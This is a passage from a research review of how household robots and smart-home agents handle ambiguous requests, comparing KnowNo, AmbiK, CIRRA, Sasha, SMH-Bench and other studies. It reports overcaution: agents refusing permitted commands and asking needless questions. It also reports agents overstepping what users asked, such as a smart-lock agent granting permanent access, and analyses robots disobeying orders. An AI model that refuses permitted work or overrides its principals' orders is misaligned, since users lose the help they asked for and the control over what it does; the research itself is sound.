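| 0.50 | 0.35 | Ask | Ask |

The rule works because a tenth scene from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It therefore has at least an 80 per cent chance of scoring no higher than the eighth calibration score, in which case the right action stays among the robot's options. This holds even if the model's confidences are poor, although the robot then has to ask for help more often. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. In tests on kitchen requests, KnowNo still met its target with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent with Google's PaLM 2.

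### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that, with the person's help, the robot will succeed in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new scenes. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration examples and adjusted the cutoff so that the guarantee would hold for 99 per cent of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For multi-step tasks, they scored each example by the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence.

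The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- New scenes come from the same mix as the calibration examples.
- The person answers correctly.
- The text given to the model describes the relevant objects.
- The robot can carry out the action it chooses.

The first is difficult in a home, where a robot calibrated on weekday breakfasts may have to help with a birthday party. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the examples from the robot's own user, who would say what she meant each time. In their experiments, labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

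The guarantee also holds only on average across requests. If four requests in five are clear and the robot always gets them right, it could fail three-quarters of the ambiguous ones and still succeed 85 per cent of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25). A single value of ε weights all mistakes equally, whereas under the guess-or-ask inequality the robot needs more confidence to throw something out than to pass a book.

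Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent. Some requests required general knowledge, such as one to dispose of "it" when an apple and a bottle of water were on the counter and one of them was rotten. The comparison method, Simple Set, treats the model's confidences as accurate and adds options until their combined confidence reaches a chosen total.

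| | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for plans. The 11-point drop between planning and completion comes from the robot's physical execution, which the guarantee leaves out.

KnowNo also asked a lot, with 67 questions per 100 scenes. The model's first choice was wrong in only about 38 of those scenes, so at least roughly 29 of the questions came when it was already right. In a second test, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person with strong tastes, only some of which the model knew. KnowNo asked at 58 per cent of steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. For comparison, *AmbiK* cites estimates that clarifications make up about 4 per cent of spontaneous conversation and 11 per cent of exchanges in which one person follows another's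 instructions. Ren and colleagues chose many of their requests because they were ambiguous, so a robot in a real home should need to ask less often than in their tests.

### AmbiK: the same kitchen task, clear and ambiguous

KnowNo's test can't show whether the robot asks at the right moments, because it scores success and the number of questions separately. AmbiK can show this because it pairs each of its 1,000 clear kitchen tasks with an ambiguous version that differs by as few words as possible. For example, "Fill the glass food storage container with honey" becomes "Fill the food storage container with honey" in a kitchen that also has a plastic container. Language models wrote both versions, and three people checked them. The average kitchen has about 23 objects, compared with three or four in KnowNo's scenes.

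The dataset sorts ambiguous tasks by the knowledge that would settle them:

| Type | Share | Example | Should the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | Which mug to pour the coffee into | Yes |
| Common sense | 42.5% | What to toast the bread in | No |
| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate to microwave the buffalo wings on | No, any microwave-safe plate will do |

This is more useful to a robot than a grammatical classification, because "a mug" and "a plate" are equally vague phrases, but a sensible helper asks about only one of them.

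Each task in AmbiK also starts with no history, so the robot can't use earlier actions or requests, which are the evidence that FISER and CLIPS depend on. If someone has just said "Bring me the ceramic cup" and then asks for "the cup" on the table, a listener would know which cup she means, but AmbiK would not give the robot the first request. This is partly why preferences always call for a question in AmbiK.

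The dataset's makers tested KnowNo and four other methods. LAP adds a check on whether each action is possible and safe. LofreeCP estimates confidence by sampling the model's answer many times. Binary has the model label its own answer certain or uncertain, and No Help never asks. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all long out of date. The table gives the share of tasks on which the robot asked:

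| | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ideal* | *0%* | *100%* | *0%* | *0%* |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-2-7B | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |
| Binary, all models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

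No method asked noticeably more often when a question was needed than when it wasn't. With Llama-3-8B, KnowNo missed half the necessary questions and asked needlessly on about half of the other tasks, which is no better than chance. LofreeCP with GPT-4 missed 82 per cent of the necessary questions and was slightly more likely to ask about a clear task than about one that depended on the user's preference.

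Overall accuracy would hide this because only 420 of the 2,000 tasks call for a question, so a robot that never asks makes the right decision 79 per cent of the time.

The zeros for GPT are hard to reconcile with KnowNo's rule. AmbiK attributes them to overconfidence, since GPT models put nearly all their probability on one option, but calibration is meant to correct for overconfidence. If a model is often confidently wrong, the right actions in the calibration examples get low confidence, so the confidence threshold drops and the robot asks more often. This happened with GPT-3.5 on KnowNo's kitchen tasks, both in the original study and in AmbiK's replication.

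Two of AmbiK's own measures also conflict. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo reportedly kept more actions for the ambiguous version of a request than for the unambiguous one in 27 per cent of pairs. By the dataset's definitions, KnowNo must then have kept at least two actions and asked a question, yet the reported share of questions is zero. The GPT results are therefore weak evidence against conformal prediction. The Llama results are more convincing and show a limit of the method itself. Calibration can set how often a robot asks, but if the model is no less confident on ambiguous requests, the robot will ask at the wrong times.

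AmbiK says that an obvious question is less annoying when it concerns safety, but its measure counts such a question as a mistake like any other.

### CIRRA: never fill in the gap

A robot could follow a fixed rule about what it may assume instead of relying on confidence. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for a robot that receives a new request while it is still busy with an earlier one. A language model checks whether every action in the request matches exactly one of the robot's skills and has a clear location. If not, the robot asks a specific question instead of inferring the missing part, and offers a short list of answers that fit its skills and the rooms of the house.

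Zhang and colleagues wrote 120 test episodes in a simulated home with eight rooms. In each, the robot receives a new request and has to choose between working it into its current task, leaving it for later, interrupting that task to do it immediately, and asking. Asking is the right choice in 21 episodes, including those with the requests "Bring me my mug" and "Add my usual sauce".

With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, CIRRA made the right choice in 74.2 per cent of episodes, compared with 59.2 per cent when the same model chose directly, without CIRRA's rules. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the figures were 91.6 and 87.5 per cent, a difference of about five episodes, so the rules help less when the model understands language better.

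In most of its 31 errors with the 8B model, CIRRA asked a question when the robot should have acted. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength because a needless question does less harm than a wrong action, but the user still has to answer it. CIRRA asked a question in at least 16 of the 99 episodes that needed none. Even if it also asked in all 21 episodes that did need one, at least 43 per cent of its questions (16 of 37) were needless.

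Some of the "necessary" questions also look needless. Under the benchmark's rules, vague destinations such as "out" never count as a room, so the right response to "The kitchen recycling goes out too" is to ask where. Nine of the 21 episodes come from this rule. A person helping in the house would take the recycling to the bin, and the request would probably count as common sense in AmbiK, but a robot that correctly inferred the destination would lose marks.

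Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much of people's time or patience the questions took. Each episode ends once the robot has decided what to do, so nobody answers its question and the score doesn't measure whether asking helped. They also tested CIRRA on a humanoid robot, but those trials didn't include asking questions.

### Inferring intentions to decide when to ask

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) combines KnowNo's calibration with explicit inference. A robot arm puts a cup in one of two bins, or a block in one of two holes, after requests such as "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole". The robot predicts the results of ten possible movements, and a vision-language model judges which result fits the request.

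All ten movements may lead to the right-hand hole, and a model that only compares those options will confidently pick that hole without considering that the user may be left-handed. To avoid this, the model first lists possible intentions with their probabilities. It then scores each option under each intention and averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities, as in Liu and colleagues' formula for conversations.

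The possibility of a left-handed user now shifts some probability to "none of the above". Conformal prediction then sets the cutoff, as in KnowNo. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm by hand, because a verbal answer wouldn't enable it to produce the missing movement.

This scoring gave the best balance between keeping the right option and asking few questions in all three tasks. Telling the model to reason step by step instead made it ask nearly every time. Longer reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-5.4-mini in the REVOIR tests. Listing intentions with probabilities seems to help because it shows how uncertain the model is.

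On ambiguous requests, asking raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a version that used the same kind of model to pick movements without calibration or questions. With 20 ambiguous trials per task, this is a difference of three successes, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

KnowNo and this method also treat harmless choices differently. If a person asks for a soda and would accept either the Coke or the Sprite, Ren and colleagues need only one acceptable drink to remain after filtering. Yuan and colleagues want every acceptable option to remain, so that the robot asks instead of guessing at an unstated preference. This protects people who do have a preference, but it bothers those who don't.

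### Questions people can answer

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person answers the robot's question correctly, which depends partly on the question. In *CATWAY* (2026), robots choose between carrying out an instruction, asking a follow-up question and refusing. The question is always "Could you clarify exactly what you want me to do?", so the person has to work out what was unclear.

Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, have the robot ask about one visible feature, chosen by information gain. This is the expected drop in entropy H, a measure of uncertainty, over the set C of candidate objects:

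IG(feature) = H(C) − H(C | feature)

Suppose there are four mugs, two blue, one red and one white, and each is equally likely to be the one the user wants. The uncertainty is 2 bits. Asking about colour leaves 1 bit if the answer is blue and none otherwise, so it removes 1.5 bits on average. If three of the mugs are large and one is small, asking about size removes only 0.8 bits on average, so the robot should ask about colour.

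When two features are equally informative, the robot asks about the one people find easier to remember. In a survey of 1,200 people, printed text and colour usually ranked highest, while size and material ranked low. On scenes with everyday objects from a university campus, one question chosen this way led to the right object in 88.5 per cent of cases, compared with 79.4 per cent when a vision-language model wrote its own question and 73.7 per cent when the model had to ask about a single feature of its choice. People also found the questions chosen by the robot's method easiest to answer.

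The test favours the method somewhat, because Terashima and colleagues chose scenes where one good question could resolve the ambiguity, and people could see the objects while answering. The method also treats all candidates as equally likely. A robot that had watched the person could start from unequal probabilities and ask only about the two mugs she was probably choosing between.

Models can also learn to ask better questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded Qwen3-8B for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. In a study with 76 people, the trained model produced images closer to what they wanted, with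 fewer questions and in less time.

Without asking questions, the model recovered only about 14 per cent of the details, whether or not it had been trained. General knowledge was little help in guessing arbitrary details of a particular photograph. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less. These results concern pictures, but a household robot that asked too few questions would also start work before it knew enough.

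### Do the newest models stop by themselves?

All of these methods date from a period when models rarely noticed ambiguity unaided. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is still true, though with agents that handled records such as bookings and accounts, not household tasks. They received requests like "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations fit the name. Cancelling was irreversible, so the agent should have asked which one.

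Zhao and colleagues varied what the agent's search returned, and measured how often it went ahead:

| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

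The newest models stopped every time the search showed a second match. When the search returned only the number of matches, they looked up the other reservation and then stopped. So a current model may need no special method to notice this kind of ambiguity.

In the last row, the models had no way of knowing which situation they were in. Zhao and colleagues prove that if two situations look the same to an agent whatever it checks, the agent must be equally likely to act in both before it asks. Being more cautious doesn't change this. The note made the newest models hold back almost as much when there was only one reservation as when there was more than one, so they also stopped when they could safely have gone ahead.

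A home has many places where a robot can miss an object. If a person asks for "the blue mug" and means the one in the dishwasher, but the robot's list of objects includes only a different blue mug, even an excellent model will confidently bring the wrong one. KnowNo also has this weakness, because it assumes that the text describes every relevant object. In these cases, better perception would help more than better judgement about when to ask.

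### What inference can settle and what only the person can

The same proof suggests a test for household requests. The robot can infer which reading is meant only if something it knows or can find out is more likely under one reading than another.

AmbiK's common-sense and safety tasks pass this test because a robot can know before it enters the house that people toast bread in toasters and don't want metal in the microwave. The request "Pass that from the sofa" also passes if the robot saw the books go into the box, and "the heated one" passes if it heard the conversation about the potato.

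Robots often can't infer facts about the household's past. *OntoPlan* (2026) includes a request to fetch "the vase Anna gifted me" and another to put coffee cups back where they were before the guests came. The robot failed at both tasks when its questions got a fixed automatic reply, and succeeded when the user answered. Reasoning about vases can't reveal who gave one to whom. A robot would know if it had been there when Anna brought the vase, and if it remembers the user's answer, it needs to ask only once.

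A robot can infer some preferences from habits but has to ask about others. If it has seen someone take the ceramic mug every morning, it has good evidence of which mug to use for that person's coffee, much as REVOIR had good evidence about users it knew. But habits can't show that the person wants apples today instead of bananas, as in HandMeThat's Level 4 picnic, so the robot has to ask.

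## Vague commands to smart-home agents

Smart-home agents, which control lights, heating and appliances through software, receive some requests that don't refer to one particular thing, such as "make it cozy in here". The agent has to choose which devices to use and how to set each one. Someone who asks a robot for "the blue mug" has one object in mind, which the robot has to identify, but many combinations of devices and settings might please a person who wants a cozy room, and that person may not have a particular one in mind.

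*Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents an early language-model system for vague smart-home commands. It studies commands ranging from "lighten up the kitchen in the morning", which names a room, to "help me wake up", which names neither a device nor an action.

### How people judged GPT-4's choices

King and colleagues began with a simple prototype, a single prompt that gave GPT-4 the command and a list of the home's rooms, devices and settings, and told it to choose new settings or refuse. They tried 40 commands in three model homes, the first of which had only lights. Twenty people then rated the 120 plans, and each plan received five ratings.

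About 47 per cent of the plans got consistently high ratings. For "help me wind down", GPT-4 dimmed the lights in two rooms and turned off the rest, lowered the speaker's volume, switched off the television and set a comfortable temperature. Raters disagreed about another 40 per cent. When the command was "let the guest in" and the home had only lights, GPT-4 turned on the entry light. One rater thought this was a good use of what was available, while another thought the system should have said that it couldn't open the door.

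Raters were harshest about plans that acted even though the home had no suitable device. For example, when told to stop cleaning after sunset in a home without a cleaning robot, GPT-4 sent an instruction to the smart speaker.

### From a goal to device settings

Sasha, the system that King and colleagues designed in response, splits the work into five steps:

1. Clarifying: the model checks whether any device in the home is relevant to the command. If none is, Sasha tells the person and lets her explain.
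2. Filtering: the model picks the smallest set of relevant devices.
3. Planning: the model chooses a setting for each one.
4. Execution: ordinary software sends the settings to the devices.
5. Feedback: Sasha describes what it did, and the person can ask for changes.

Sasha's first step looks for devices relevant to the request. If someone says "I'm tired" in a home with a coffee maker, this step should identify the coffee maker as relevant. In a home with only lights, Sasha would probably find nothing relevant and ask for more information. If the person adds "I need help waking up", bright lights become relevant. If the person instead says they could really use some coffee, Sasha should decline because the home has no coffee maker. Without the first step, GPT-4 responded to the coffee request by turning on a light to provide "a bright, energizing atmosphere" for getting ready for the coffee.

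Sasha reasons about the person's goal in stages but, unlike an intent-first method, never writes that goal down. The first step produces only "success" or "failure", and the second produces a list of devices.

The model scores are now out of date. With GPT-4, the steps cut the share of commands on which the system acted without a suitable device from 16 to 1 per cent, but raised the share it wrongly refused from 0 to 4 per cent. Its choice of devices hardly improved, so nearly all the benefit came from refusing commands when no device was suitable.

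A weaker model can refuse far too often. In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) rebuilt Sasha on Llama 3.2-3B, a model small enough to run at home, and switched off the feedback step. This version succeeded on only 30 per cent of 30 ambiguous commands, mostly because it declined to act. Three other systems on the same model scored between 84 and 92 per cent.

King and colleagues also invited seven people to use Sasha in a test home. They gave 198 commands, needed about three for each goal, and gave feedback about once for every four commands. Some of their corrections reflected personal preference. When one participant left the house, Sasha turned everything off except the cleaning robot, and she said she would want that off too. Another participant, leaving for work, was pleased that Sasha had started the robot. Sasha had no long-term memory in which to record such differences.

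### How SMH-Bench makes a command ambiguous

*SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tests newer models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. It includes 150 ambiguous commands, 50 of each kind:

| What is unclear | Example | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| The state she wants | "The room is too dark." | Two lights at 80 per cent brightness and the curtains fully open |
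| The scene she has in mind | "I am going to rest for a while." | Light music on a speaker |
| A missing detail | "Use the oven to heat up my lunch." | Ask for how long, then reheat for five minutes |

To make a task, the developers give a language model a description of the home and a template for one kind of ambiguity. The model writes the vague command and may also record a clearer version that the tested agent never sees. A second model call produces the reference response, which can be a set of actions or a clarifying question. The simulator runs the actions to find the correct final state of the devices, and human reviewers check the finished task.

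If the agent acts, it succeeds only when the target devices reach the recorded state and all other devices stay as they were. If it asks a question, GPT-5 judges whether the question is about information that is really missing. GPT-5 agreed with human experts on 98 per cent of 200 sampled cases.

The rule for judging actions suits the oven example better than the others. For "I am going to rest for a while", the recorded answer is to play light music, which is a language model's idea of what a person might want. Nobody can say that this is the right response, but an agent that dimmed the lights instead would fail.

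*Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) used an even stricter scoring rule. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite exact commands more vaguely but kept the original answers. If the original command set an air conditioner to 20 degrees and the vaguer version says only "make the master bedroom cooler", 20 is still the only correct setting. Their own system, Trail, fell from 99.4 per cent accuracy on the original wording to 70.3 per cent on commands that gave only a goal. Some of that drop is probably due to missing details that no agent could have inferred.

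AdaHome's measured success can depend heavily on the scoring method. The system succeeded on 88.9 per cent of ambiguous commands when Lim and colleagues had a language model accept any appropriate outcome, but on only 20.3 per cent of the goal-only commands when Masood and colleagues required an exact match. The commands and the underlying models also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

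*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a home simulator in which devices gradually change a room's temperature and humidity. A test in this simulator could check whether the bedroom became cooler, whatever setting the agent chose.

### Scores on clear and ambiguous commands

The developers of *SMH-Bench* ran 13 models in two ways. In the direct setting, the model receives the full state of the home and answers once. In the interactive setting, it starts with a list of rooms and devices and uses tools to look up their states and control them. These are the success rates for five of the models, with "clear" meaning commands for a single operation:

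| | Direct, clear | Direct, ambiguous | Interactive, clear | Interactive, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3% | 72.7% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 61.3% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 78.0% | 94.0% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.3% | 65.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.7% | 44.7% | 69.3% | 72.0% |

In the direct setting, ambiguity lowered success by 13 to 29 points. In the interactive setting, most of that gap disappeared, and 12 of the 13 models did better on ambiguous commands than in the direct setting. Newer models have since replaced the strongest of the 13.

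This is surprising, because the interactive agent starts with less information. One reason may be that the direct setting forces the model to label each response as either an action or a question. Across all kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted 46 times when it should have asked and asked 14 times when it should have acted. GPT-5.4 made the first error 25 times and the second 60 times. The developers list no errors of this type for the interactive setting, where the agent replies in ordinary language. Looking up devices may make it easier to decide whether to ask, but scoring may also be more lenient when the agent doesn't have to label its choice.

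### Did any agent state the intent first?

The prompts in *SMH-Bench* tell agents to act if they can identify a single suitable action and to ask if they can't. They don't tell any agent to write down what the person wants first. The nearest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering. Combining the results for small, medium and large homes gives these success rates:

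| | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, clear | 61.3% | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Direct, ambiguous | 56.0% | 65.3% | 9.3 |
| Interactive, clear | 80.7% | 87.3% | 6.7 |
| Interactive, ambiguous | 79.3% | 85.3% | 6.0 |

Thinking helped with clear commands at least as much as with ambiguous ones. If it mainly helped the agent work out what the person wanted, it should have helped more with the ambiguous commands. With 150 commands in each group, the gains on ambiguous commands are also small enough to be due to chance.

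AdaHome comes closer to an intent-first method. For "guests are arriving", it writes a one-line draft that lists lighting and heating as needing changes, then chooses the settings. But Lim and colleagues didn't test AdaHome without the draft. Harmony, a system that reasons at greater length, scored slightly higher than AdaHome on ambiguous commands, at 92.2 per cent.

The system in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate "intent analysis" before it acts. On a benchmark built for the smart-home agent SAGE, it raised the share of tasks solved without unnecessary user help from 42.86 to 71.43 per cent. Those figures match three-sevenths and five-sevenths, so the difference could be as small as two tasks out of seven. The analysis mainly sorts commands by whether the home has the devices they mention. This can catch a request for a missing dehumidifier,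 but working out what someone means by "cozy" is a different problem.

### Stored preferences as evidence of intent

A record of a user's past preferences can clarify an ambiguous command. In one *SMH-Bench* task, the user says only "Time to sleep". The prompt includes a list of stored preferences, and one entry covers this phrase: an air-conditioning unit should have its target humidity set to 50 per cent, its indicator light turned off and sleep mode turned on. The agent has to find that entry and apply all three settings.

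On the 100 tasks that depend on recent events or stored preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88 per cent in the direct setting and 86 per cent in the interactive one, while GPT-5.4 scored 75 and 74. The sleep example needs little inference because the stored entry contains the exact words the user says. A harder test would check whether the agent applies the entry when she says "I'm exhausted".

Trail also stores stated preferences and nicknames, with a separate memory for each member of the household. If a user says that her usual brightness for the balcony light is 30 per cent, Trail can fill in 30 when she asks for "my usual brightness". On requests that depended on earlier turns, memory raised Trail's accuracy from 27.7 to 75.6 per cent. Qwen3.5-4B, which Masood and colleagues had trained on similar commands, reached 42.5 per cent with the whole conversation in its prompt. Storing the right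 fact in an easily searched form seems to have helped more than supplying everything the user had said.

AdaHome learns from what people accept or correct, so they don't have to state their preferences. For a new command, it finds up to ten similar past commands and gives each a weight:

w = S³ × e^(−0.1t)

S is how similar the old command is to the new one, and t is its age in days. If x is 1 when a device was on after that command and 0 when it was off, the probability that the person wants it on now is

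P(on) = Σwx / Σw

Suppose a user has said "movie night" on five evenings in a row. The lamp was off for the first four and on for the fifth, which was yesterday. The formula gives a probability of 0.24 that she wants it on tonight, so one exception doesn't outweigh the earlier four evenings. If the five movie nights were a week apart, the probability would be 0.52, because evidence loses half its weight each week and the latest occasion would count for slightly more than all the earlier ones together.

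Lim and colleagues tested AdaHome on 30 simulated sequences of eight commands. It reproduced a stable preference 87.5 per cent of the time and returned to the old preference after a temporary change 80 per cent of the time. When they instead put similar past interactions into the model's prompt, the figures were 52.5 and 10 per cent. But AdaHome learns only whether a device should be on or off, so it can't learn how bright the lights should be when someone asks for "cozy" lighting.

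### Why a lock is different from a lamp

Most of these guesses would at worst leave a room too dim or too warm, but the agents tested in *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) could also open doors. The testing program, later renamed TAI3, generates requests with valid, impossible or missing details, then searches for rewordings with the same meaning that the agent gets wrong.

One example is a smart lock with a function that grants access to guests. The function takes a start time, an end time and a choice of whether access is permanent. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, made two mistakes. When a user asked for guest access "tomorrow" without giving hours, the agent granted access for the whole day. When a user asked for weekly access, which the lock can't provide, it granted permanent access.

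The first request lacks a detail that only the user can supply. It could mean a whole day, but if the guest is coming for an hour, all-day access would let them open the door at many times the user never intended. The second request is clear, so better inference about her goal wouldn't have helped. The agent should have said that weekly access was unavailable, and could have offered to set up only the next visit.

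These mistakes are also hard to notice. A person sees at once that a lamp is too bright and can say so. A guest with too little access to a lock is stuck outside and will probably call. Too much access doesn't disrupt the visit, so there is little to alert anyone that the extra access remains afterward.

The earlier rule, to guess only when the chance of being right is above 1 − c/L, gives very different thresholds for a lamp and a lock. Suppose a question takes 5 seconds of the user's time (c). If the loss from a wrong guess (L) is the 10 seconds it takes to correct a lamp, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly granting access does as much harm as losing an hour, the threshold is about 0.999. An agent that is 95 per cent sure should therefore adjust the lamp but ask about the lock. When one command involves both kinds of device, such as getting the house ready for a guest, the agent could turn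 on the lights and heating immediately and ask only about the door.

The researchers recognise that some mistaken actions are more dangerous than others, but their scores don't reflect this. King and colleagues warned that unwanted actions are riskier in homes with smart locks, yet scored plans by whether the devices were relevant. Lim and colleagues' AdaHome asks for confirmation before carrying out ambiguous commands, partly to avoid unlocking a door by mistake, but their main comparison left out user feedback. Feng and colleagues count every error equally.

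Trail refuses when its confidence is too low, but it uses the same threshold of 0.27 for every device. If a refusal is about as bad for the user as being asked a question, that threshold makes sense only when a wrong action is about 1.4 times as bad. That could be true of a lamp but not of a front door.

*SMH-Bench* includes locks among its devices and marks each task as passed or failed, so an agent loses as many points for getting a lamp wrong as for leaving a door unlocked.

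## When the inferred goal is wrong

An agent that infers a goal can do worse than one that infers nothing, because it may act confidently on something the person never wanted. GPT-4 Turbo did this when it fetched a radish for someone's soup, and the smart-lock agent made a similar mistake when it gave a guest access for a whole day. Both requests were incomplete, so the agent had to infer the rest. The risk is easier to analyse when the order is clear and the robot only has to decide whether to follow it.

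### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who supervises a robot. At each step she orders an action, and the robot chooses whether to obey. They share the goal of doing what is best for her, but only she knows what that is. Every action has features, such as the size of a mug, and a list of weights, θ, records how much she cares about each feature. The robot has to estimate θ from her orders.

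She usually orders the best action but sometimes slips. The probability that she orders action a is

P(a) ∝ exp(Q(a; θ)/β)

where Q is the value of the action to her and β measures how error-prone she is. When β is close to 0 she always gives the best order, and when it is very large her orders are random. (In CLIPS, a higher β meant a more efficient person.) Milli and colleagues call the robot's average gain over simply obeying its autonomy advantage:

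Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(her order)]

A robot's advantage is how much more value a person gets from it, on average, than from a robot that always obeys her. Milli and colleagues prove that this advantage is never negative for a robot that weighs everything she might want by its probability, as long as its model of her is right. Obeying is one of the options the robot compares, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. It always obeys only if she never makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain, although it also learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

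An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Each morning a person asks for either a large mug or a small one with a lid. When she drinks her coffee at home, the large mug is worth 2 points to her and the small one 1. With β at 1, she asks for the large mug on 73 per cent of these mornings and for the small one on the rest, because she is half asleep. One morning in five she drinks her coffee in the car, where the small mug is worth 3 points because of its lid and the large one is worth nothing. The difference in value is larger, so she asks for the small mug on 95 per cent of those mornings.

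| Robot | Morning at home | Morning in the car | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 1.73 | 2.86 | 1.96 |
| Has learned what she likes, including lids in the car | 2 | 3 | 2.20 |
| Has learned what she likes, but considers only size | 2 | 0 | 1.60 |

The third robot notices that she asks for the large mug on 59 per cent of mornings and concludes that she prefers large mugs. Its model doesn't account for lids. When she asks for the small mug on her way to the car, the robot treats the request as a mistake and brings the large one. It does better than an obedient robot on four mornings in five but still loses 0.36 points a day on average. It would come out ahead if she drove on fewer than about one morning in 12.

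Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. When the robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often, and its advantage could become negative. Adding features she didn't care about was much less harmful. It made the robot more obedient, since a model with more features can explain more of her orders, and the robot's advantage stayed positive. A designer who isn't sure whether lids matter should include them in the model.

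A robot can sometimes detect that its model is incomplete. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey the first ten orders and check whether its model could explain each one separately. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this avoided much of the loss from missing features. The check would not help with the mugs, because a liking for small mugs explains any single order for the small one. It would work if there were also a medium mug and she asked for it, because a model in which bigger is always better or always worse can't explain choosing the middle size.

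They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are better. That advice is harder to apply to an ambiguous request such as "pass that", because the robot has no complete order to obey and literal execution would also be a guess. The advice does apply when the wording is clear, and the FISER results support it. On requests that needed no interpretation, the multi-staged network scored 17 points lower when it also predicted the person's goal.

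### Goals the person never had

The third robot in the mug example missed something the person wanted. A robot can also add something she didn't want, and *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) measured how often language models do this.

They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains from planning competitions. The domains are puzzles written in formal notation, a long way from a real home:

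- Blocksworld: stacking blocks
- Childsnack: making and serving sandwiches
- Driverlog: moving packages by truck
- Rovers: collecting samples and images on another planet
- Satellite: pointing instruments and taking pictures

In each problem, a simulated person has a goal made up of two to six facts, such as block 5 being on block 1. The robot's version of the problem leaves out at least one of these facts. The person is mistaken about the starting situation and has a plan that would work only if she were right. A language model receives her plan and both versions of the problem, but the only goal it is shown is the robot's partial one, and it has to list everything she wants. An answer is fully correct only if it includes every fact in her goal and no others.

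Sikes and Sreedharan first asked the models for the answer directly, and none generated a question without being told to. In a second experiment, they told each model to write questions about the person's goals. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a language model with access to the true goals, to answer as the person. Each model then attempted the task again with those answers in its prompt.

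The table shows results for Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, the two models that finished most of the problems. In each cell, the first figure is for answering directly and the second is for answering after questions, with otherwise the same wording.

| | Gemma: invented a goal | Qwen: invented a goal | Gemma: fully correct | Qwen: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 19% / 38% | 25% / 38% | 13% / 42% | 19% / 27% |
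| Childsnack | 19% / 39% | 12% / 51% | 20% / 18% | 24% / 13% |
| Driverlog | 7% / 23% | 7% / 41% | 31% / 32% | 39% / 31% |
| Rovers | 22% / 44% | 5% / 34% | 22% / 21% | 52% / 37% |
| Satellite | 17% / 21% | 5% / 19% | 4% / 8% | 12% / 11% |

Invented goals, which the person never had, were more common in answers after questions than in direct answers in all ten comparisons. A second wording of the prompt gave similar results, apart from a small fall for Gemma in Rovers and no change in Satellite. Across both wordings and all the models in the main results, 3 to 82 per cent of direct answers contained an invented goal, compared with 16 to 88 per cent of answers after questions. The highest figures come from Mistral-Small-24B, which finished enough problems only in Blocksworld. Without it, the highest figure after questions is 53 per cent.

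Asking questions helped in Blocksworld, where Gemma's share of fully correct answers more than tripled. Gemma also found more of the hidden facts in every domain. In Rovers, it found 60 per cent of them, up from 48 per cent. But it also invented goals in twice as many answers there, so it got slightly fewer problems fully right. In four of the five domains, Qwen did worse after asking questions.

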